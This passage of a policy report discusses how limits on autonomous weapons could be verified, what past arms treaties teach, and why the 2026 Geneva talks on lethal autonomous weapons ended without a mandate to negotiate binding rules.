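A more ambitious method would let inspectors approve a specific program and watch engineers load it. The drone would encrypt the program with a key unique to its own hardware, and inspectors would record a hash of the result. They could later check that hash on the drone, or possibly on its wreckage, without reading the program. Nobody is known to have built the necessary hardware, and Harack and colleagues think doing so might take several years of focused work. A state could still cheat by hiding a second computer in the drone.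 Honest states would also object, because every update would need a new inspection and armies at war may want to fix faults every few weeks.

Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules for AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They are much more hopeful about data centres, where inspectors could monitor large banks of chips. Fujimoto and Benz propose taking advantage of this by limiting the computing power that goes into military AI, if research shows that more computing power brings more risk. Such a limit could restrain the large models used to advise commanders, but it would hardly affect the narrow target-recognition program in a small drone, which takes far less computing power to train.

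Governments have more leverage over their weapons suppliers than over their rivals. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) recommends that African governments require suppliers to declare a weapon's autonomous functions, share test evidence and accept checks by regional experts at delivery and after updates. A supplier could still deliver a weapon that matches its declaration and hide a new function in a later update, but it would risk losing the contract. The United States and China don't buy weapons from each other, so neither can make such demands of the other.

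### Counting craft and watching from outside

Inspectors can see whether a craft carries weapons and has room for a crew, so Gubrud and Altmann thought a ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be straightforward to check. Altmann now thinks it is too late for such a ban, because around 40 countries own armed drones and won't give them up. A cap on large craft is still possible. Satellites can count boats in harbour that are the size of China's 58-metre Killer Whale, and a treaty could cover smaller craft by limiting their launchers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how the SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of ballistic missile launchers. The later START I treaty brought hundreds of inspections in its first few years.

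Such a count would not work for small drones, since an army can hide them in trucks, as Ukraine did before attacking Russia's bomber bases. With larger craft, a country could cheat by building boats with empty gun mounts and storing the guns nearby.

States may not want to reveal where all their craft are, even to prove that they are under a cap. In 1990 the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed a way for NATO and the Soviet Union to declare their forces using sealed commitments, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). A navy today could hand over a hash of each base's list of craft. Its rival would pick a few bases at random, ask for those lists and send inspectors to compare them with the craft on site. The navy couldn't rewrite a list after learning which bases the rival had chosen, but it could keep craft at a base it had never declared.

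Observers can also look for signs of autonomy in exercises and combat. If ten operators each need 30 seconds to approve an attack, they can approve 20 a minute, so 200 attacks in a minute would show that people weren't approving each one. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends looking for reactions that are too fast for people and examining wreckage. He thinks a drone that can't receive commands probably operated alone, and one without a specialised AI chip probably lacked autonomy. Both clues can mislead, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a receiver and a Harpy doesn't need an AI chip. A state could also cheat by programming its drones to react at human speed in exercises and removing the delay in wartime.

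In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that inspections and national intelligence together should reveal any cheating large enough to threaten a rival's security. This is plausible for a new kind of swarm that needs months of outdoor trials, but much less so for a fleet of remotely piloted boats whose owner has software ready to load that would make them autonomous.

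A closed area is easier to check because inspectors don't need access to the craft. Radar, satellites and patrols can detect most large boats and aircraft that enter. If the rule bars every uncrewed craft above a certain size, nobody has to work out which ones are armed or autonomous. In 1817, Britain and the United States made a similar agreement to keep no more than four small warships each on the Great Lakes and Lake Champlain, where a larger fleet would have been hard to hide. A state could still cheat today by sending craft underwater, or by claiming that a boat had lost its communications link and drifted in.

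### A treaty that counted tanks and a ban that spread

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also capped their artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Governments exchanged photographs and figures, inspectors counted equipment at bases, and states destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

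The Soviet Union tried to get round the limits. It moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals before signing the treaty, which was legal, and reassigned three army divisions to coastal defence, claiming that this exempted their equipment. Western governments noticed, and in 1991 Moscow agreed to offset the divisions' equipment with cuts elsewhere. The treaty passed Nitze's test on that occasion, but inspections couldn't stop Russia from suspending its participation in 2007 and leaving in 2023.

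The Convention on Cluster Munitions, agreed in 2008, bans bombs and shells that scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode on impact and later kill civilians. It has no inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks and pass national laws, and private groups track compliance. According to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), 111 states have signed the convention. By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared.

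The United States, Russia and China never joined the convention banning cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons in their war. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban still damages the reputation of states that use them. It may also have affected industry, since the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, partly because of the political climate. But the fear of losing a war outweighed the stigma. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

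The tank treaty is a good model for limiting large uncrewed boats and jets, which are expensive, hard to hide and slow to build. It is a poor model for small drones, or for any rule about software, because it counts tanks regardless of the software they run. Rules on autonomous weapons could borrow self-reporting, national laws and private monitors from the cluster munitions ban. But although investigators can identify a cluster munition from its unexploded bomblets, they can't tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target.

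### Which limits states could check

This ranking runs from the easiest limit to check to the hardest.

| Limit | Can rivals check it? | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Areas closed to all large uncrewed craft, except underwater | Now | Radar, satellites and patrols |
| Number of large craft and launchers | Now, with inspections | Counting and exchanges of data |
| Range of large craft | Roughly, now | Size, fuel capacity and observed trials |
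| Human approval of each attack | Needs new methods | Sealed records, after the event |
| Length of unsupervised missions | Needs new methods | Sealed records of each contact with an operator |
| No attacks on nuclear forces | Mostly trust | Closed areas around fixed sites |
| No attacks on people | Trust | Witnesses and wreckage, after the event |
| Number of small drones | Trust | Intelligence on factories |

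The limits that states can verify now mostly reduce encounters. Requiring human approval would do more to prevent misreading and runaway exchanges, but states can't yet verify it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Rival navies could start by closing one strait to autonomous boats and counting their large ones, while testing glass boxes on a single type of craft.

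Limits that rest on trust may still be worth having. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has a system for checking compliance. The United States, China and Russia all joined the laser ban. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40 percent of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 have no oversight at all, though that figure doesn't measure how often trust works. Trust failed badly when the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

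In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the German think tank cep argues that if Western states adopt rules on human control without verifiable international commitments, they take on burdens that their rivals avoid. This is a strong objection to requiring human approval in a war with heavy jamming, where the side that cheated could gain a great deal. It is much weaker where cheating would gain little, as with blinding lasers, which were never likely to win a war, or an autonomous strike on a nuclear warning radar, which could bring disaster on the state that launched it.

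An unverifiable promise can also matter when two militaries would both prefer restraint. In the earlier assurance game, each side tests its weapons fully only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will. A public commitment that raised this confidence from 60 to 70 percent would lead both sides to test fully. The same commitment would not change either side's choice in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by rushing whatever the other does.

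## Negotiations so far and why the major powers have not agreed

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 members, but most of its rules are in five protocols on particular weapons and hazards, such as landmines and incendiary bombs, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The most encouraging precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them before any army was known to have used them in battle. It had 111 members by May 2026, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

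The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection stops a proposal. This keeps the major military powers in the talks, because the others can't outvote them. But members also need consensus on the agenda and on who may speak, so a state can hold up a meeting before discussion of weapons begins. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, so the members met informally.

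### Twelve years of expert talks

The members held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The experts were to list what an agreement might contain, but no member promised to write one. The list was also provisional, because under the group's December 2025 draft "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS, 2025). A state could therefore withdraw its agreement on one paragraph because it disliked another.

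In September 2025, before the list was finished, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. A year later, over 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final elements, which provide that states should keep these weapons under responsible human command, set suitable limits on each operation, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much, and they can't transfer responsibility to the machine. The Red Cross complained that the experts had restated general principles of the law of war without agreeing on anything to prohibit. The final version omitted a widely supported ban on autonomous weapons that behave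 unpredictably, which might have done more than any other proposal to prevent accidents between rival forces.

### The November 2026 conference

The members met from 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. They had three main proposals in front of them.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
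| Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| **What the members adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Diplomats had expected it to contest the right of observers such as the European Union to speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

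During the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so the count includes some that might join the talks and then reject the treaty. The 98 are still a clear majority in favour of starting negotiations.

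*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed behind closed doors. It appeared in a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the outcome, but the account fits the final text. By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of Peru's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The treaty's supporters then conceded twice, first accepting an instrument with a presumption that it would become a protocol, and then one without that presumption.

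At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone. There were rumours among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

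The change of verb probably matters less than it seems. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding treaty five years later. But that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention, while the weapons experts don't know what kind of document they are writing.

Under the final document, the experts will consider how existing law applies to these weapons and whether states need to codify it or develop it further. They will also recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They meet for ten days in 2027, at an estimated cost of $348,700, and for ten more in 2028. This goes beyond the old mandate because the experts must now write the instrument itself. But they must agree on their report by consensus, and the members must then act on it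 by consensus, so a state that opposes a binding protocol can block it at either stage. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

China joined the consensus. Published accounts of the last night name Russia as the holdout and the United States as the other main opponent of binding rules, and they describe no Chinese objection. This is weak evidence that China would have accepted negotiations, because under a consensus rule a government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another blocks it. Once Russia had refused, neither the United States nor China had to show whether it would have blocked the proposal too.

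### Votes and voluntary declarations

On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. A similar resolution passed the committee in 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Assembly resolutions on such matters aren't binding, but the votes show that few governments openly oppose talks, although those few include two of the three powers in this race.

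Governments have also tried voluntary declarations at a series of summits on responsible military AI. The third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*, a declaration meant to put the principles of the first two into practice. Only 35 of the 85 countries taking part signed it, according to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel did not sign.

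| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit in The Hague, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not |
| Summit in Seoul, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not | Did not |
| Summit in Spain, 2026 | Did not | Did not | Did not |
| Assembly committee, 2024 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Assembly committee, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Assembly committee, 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against |

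The Dutch organisers of the 2023 summit hadn't invited Russia, so its absence from that declaration is weak evidence of its position. The American record changed with the administration. President Biden's diplomats supported the summits and voted for the 2024 resolution, but they didn't want a binding treaty either. The American preference for voluntary rules has lasted longer than the country's voting positions, which a future president could easily reverse.

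The United States' refusal to endorse the voluntary summit declaration in Spain is awkward for its position in Geneva, where it argued nine months later that a voluntary document would be best. One possible defence is that the declaration covered all military AI, including decision-support software, and a government might accept voluntary rules on weapons alone. The experts' work in 2027 will test whether the United States would accept such rules.

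### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The clearest commitment between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The commitment isn't a treaty and neither side can verify the other's compliance, but neither has much to gain by breaking it, since hardly any leader would want software to start a nuclear war. It doesn't cover a conventional weapon that hits a nuclear radar or submarine by mistake, which is a more likely way for an autonomous strike system to cause a nuclear crisis.

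Accounts of the Shenzhen talks in November 2026 differ. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that President Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, describing an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

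The sentence most relevant to these weapons exists only as one American official's description. China's wording is broader, because it covers all AI, but it doesn't mention weapons. "Involved" is also a weak word, since an officer who sends out a boat in the morning with permission to fire on approaching warships is involved in whatever the boat does that afternoon. If the two governments meant that a person must approve each attack, they would need to put that in writing, and the Pentagon would have to change its policy, which doesn't require such approval.

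The 2024 sentence and the Shenzhen remarks could still be a useful starting point, since Chinese diplomats can now quote Bessent and American diplomats can quote China's account. But neither quotation would help a captain predict what a rival boat is about to do.

### Why each power holds back

In a paper for the November conference, the United States favored a voluntary document on the grounds that states can revise it as technology and tactics change, and can apply it at once without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

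The point about revision is good because drone software can change every few weeks, while a treaty can take years to amend. The point about speed is weaker because the American plan allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version, a year or more after the other two proposals would have produced a draft protocol. Ratification would reduce some of that lead, as the blinding-laser protocol, for example, took almost three years to enter into force.

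Much of the reluctance comes from fear of cheating, because rivals can't yet verify that a person approves each attack. The convention's exit rules make this worse. A member that gives notice to leave must wait a year, and if it is then at war, it must keep obeying until the war ends. If the US Navy found in the first week of a war over Taiwan that Chinese boats were firing without human approval, the United States could not withdraw in time, and its lawyers would need another legal ground for letting American boats do the same. A voluntary document would leave the United States free to respond in kind, but that freedom would give China less reason to rely on the document.

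Russia still holds that the existing law of war is enough. Jurist reports that during the conference it also cited an earlier paper in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it doesn't settle how long a drone may search for targets without supervision, or how large an area it may cover. Two commanders could therefore reach very different answers from the same law.

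Military need is probably at least as important a reason. Given the jamming in Ukraine, a rule requiring a person's approval for strikes would hinder Russia every day. At the UN in May 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations cared most about human control but that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different", according to Hiebert.

Definitions are another obstacle. Russia told the experts in 2017 that they had no working examples of these weapons to study, and that civilian and military autonomy were hard to separate. The first objection is weaker now, partly because of Russia's own V2U drone, but the second still holds. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* shows that China, Russia and the United States all wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the experts' text, while critics warned that this would leave other autonomous weapons unregulated. A government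 has good reason to want narrow wording if it isn't sure which of its systems a treaty would cover, or if it is sure and wants to keep them.

China's position has been the hardest of the three to interpret. It has backed a very narrow ban but abstained when the Assembly called for negotiations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) told the UN that it "firmly supports" conventional arms control, but Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests found prototypes of AI that could identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. China may want a treaty only if its rivals join, or it may want credit for supporting one that it expects others to block. Its behaviour so far fits both explanations, and a US offer to negotiate would help show which is right.

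The three powers' reasons for not agreeing need different remedies. Better verification would reduce the fear of cheating and clearer drafting would reduce the worry about definitions, but neither would persuade a government that refuses to agree because it expects these weapons to help it win.

### A treaty without the major powers

After the conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue it elsewhere. When the convention's members failed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and they finished it the following year. Supporters of a cluster munitions ban did the same in 2008. The General Assembly can also start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

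Such a treaty could ban attacks on people and unpredictable weapons without diluting the text to satisfy Russia. It could also restrict trade in autonomous weapons. This matters because they are easy to buy or even build, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Hiebert thinks middle powers should agree on a code now and preserve it until the major powers see its value. It could take a disaster to persuade them, but governments tend to turn to whatever text is available after one.

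The mine ban treaty also influenced states that never joined. In 2014 the United States promised to stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. That influence weakened as the threat of war grew. The United States agreed to send such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

The main objection is that a treaty joined only by willing countries wouldn't bind the ones racing to field these weapons. 日本時事新聞 argues that if the United States, China, Russia and North Korea stayed out of a protocol, Japan would accept obligations while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. In 2024, Japan's government said it wanted all the countries with advanced technology to agree on effective rules rather than legally binding ones.

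This objection is stronger against a separate treaty than against a protocol to the Geneva convention. A Geneva protocol applies only between states that have joined it, so in a war with a non-member, Japan would still have to follow the general law of war but not the protocol. Japan could also restore a forbidden function quickly if it had kept the software ready. The mine and cluster munitions treaties forbid use "under any circumstances", including against states that have not joined. A new treaty on that model would restrict Japan much more, and Japan has China and Russia as neighbours.

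America's allies might use a treaty to put pressure on Washington, for instance by refusing to host autonomous boats in their ports. If Japan and the Philippines did this, the US Navy could not keep those boats in the harbours closest to Taiwan. That loss would also give both countries a reason not to join the treaty. The cluster munitions convention addressed this problem by letting members fight alongside allies that use the weapons. A similar clause would make it easier for allies to join, but would remove most of the pressure on Washington.

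### What a deal in Geneva would leave out

The Geneva talks are mainly about the law of war and the protection of civilians, for good reason. The UN says drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan's war this year, according to NPR, and people were still controlling them. Diplomats who want to stop machines from choosing such targets are trying to prevent something that could happen soon, whereas no autonomous weapon is known to have started a clash between major powers.

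But even if all three powers joined a binding protocol that included everything in the September elements, plus the Red Cross's proposed bans on attacking people and on unpredictable weapons, an uncrewed Chinese boat could still fire on an American destroyer near Taiwan in peacetime. The boat might have the standing rule described earlier, to fire on any warship that comes close and points a fire-control radar at it. A Chinese commander might have approved that rule, limited it to warships in one small area for half an hour, and kept the ability to switch the boat off by radio. If the destroyer then turned on its radar, the boat could fire before anyone ashore reacted.

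The boat could have met every condition in the protocol. Its target was military, its mission was short, and its owner could predict its behaviour, though the Americans could not. The convention applies only in armed conflict and occupation, so the protocol might not have applied until the shot started a conflict.

Parts of such a deal, including the time limits, would still help. With a working off switch, operators could stop a faulty boat after its first shot, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would press militaries to test properly. But the protocol would not set a minimum distance between the boat and the destroyer, require anyone to tell the destroyer's captain what the boat may do, or oblige Beijing to answer crisis calls.

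The countries most likely to have these encounters could settle such matters without the convention's other members. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic in the current climate. According to Yang, Geiss suggested instead that the United States and China consider a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. He didn't say what the thresholds might be. Any thresholds for software would be as hard to verify as other software limits, but the two navies could agree on distances and warnings without solving that problem.
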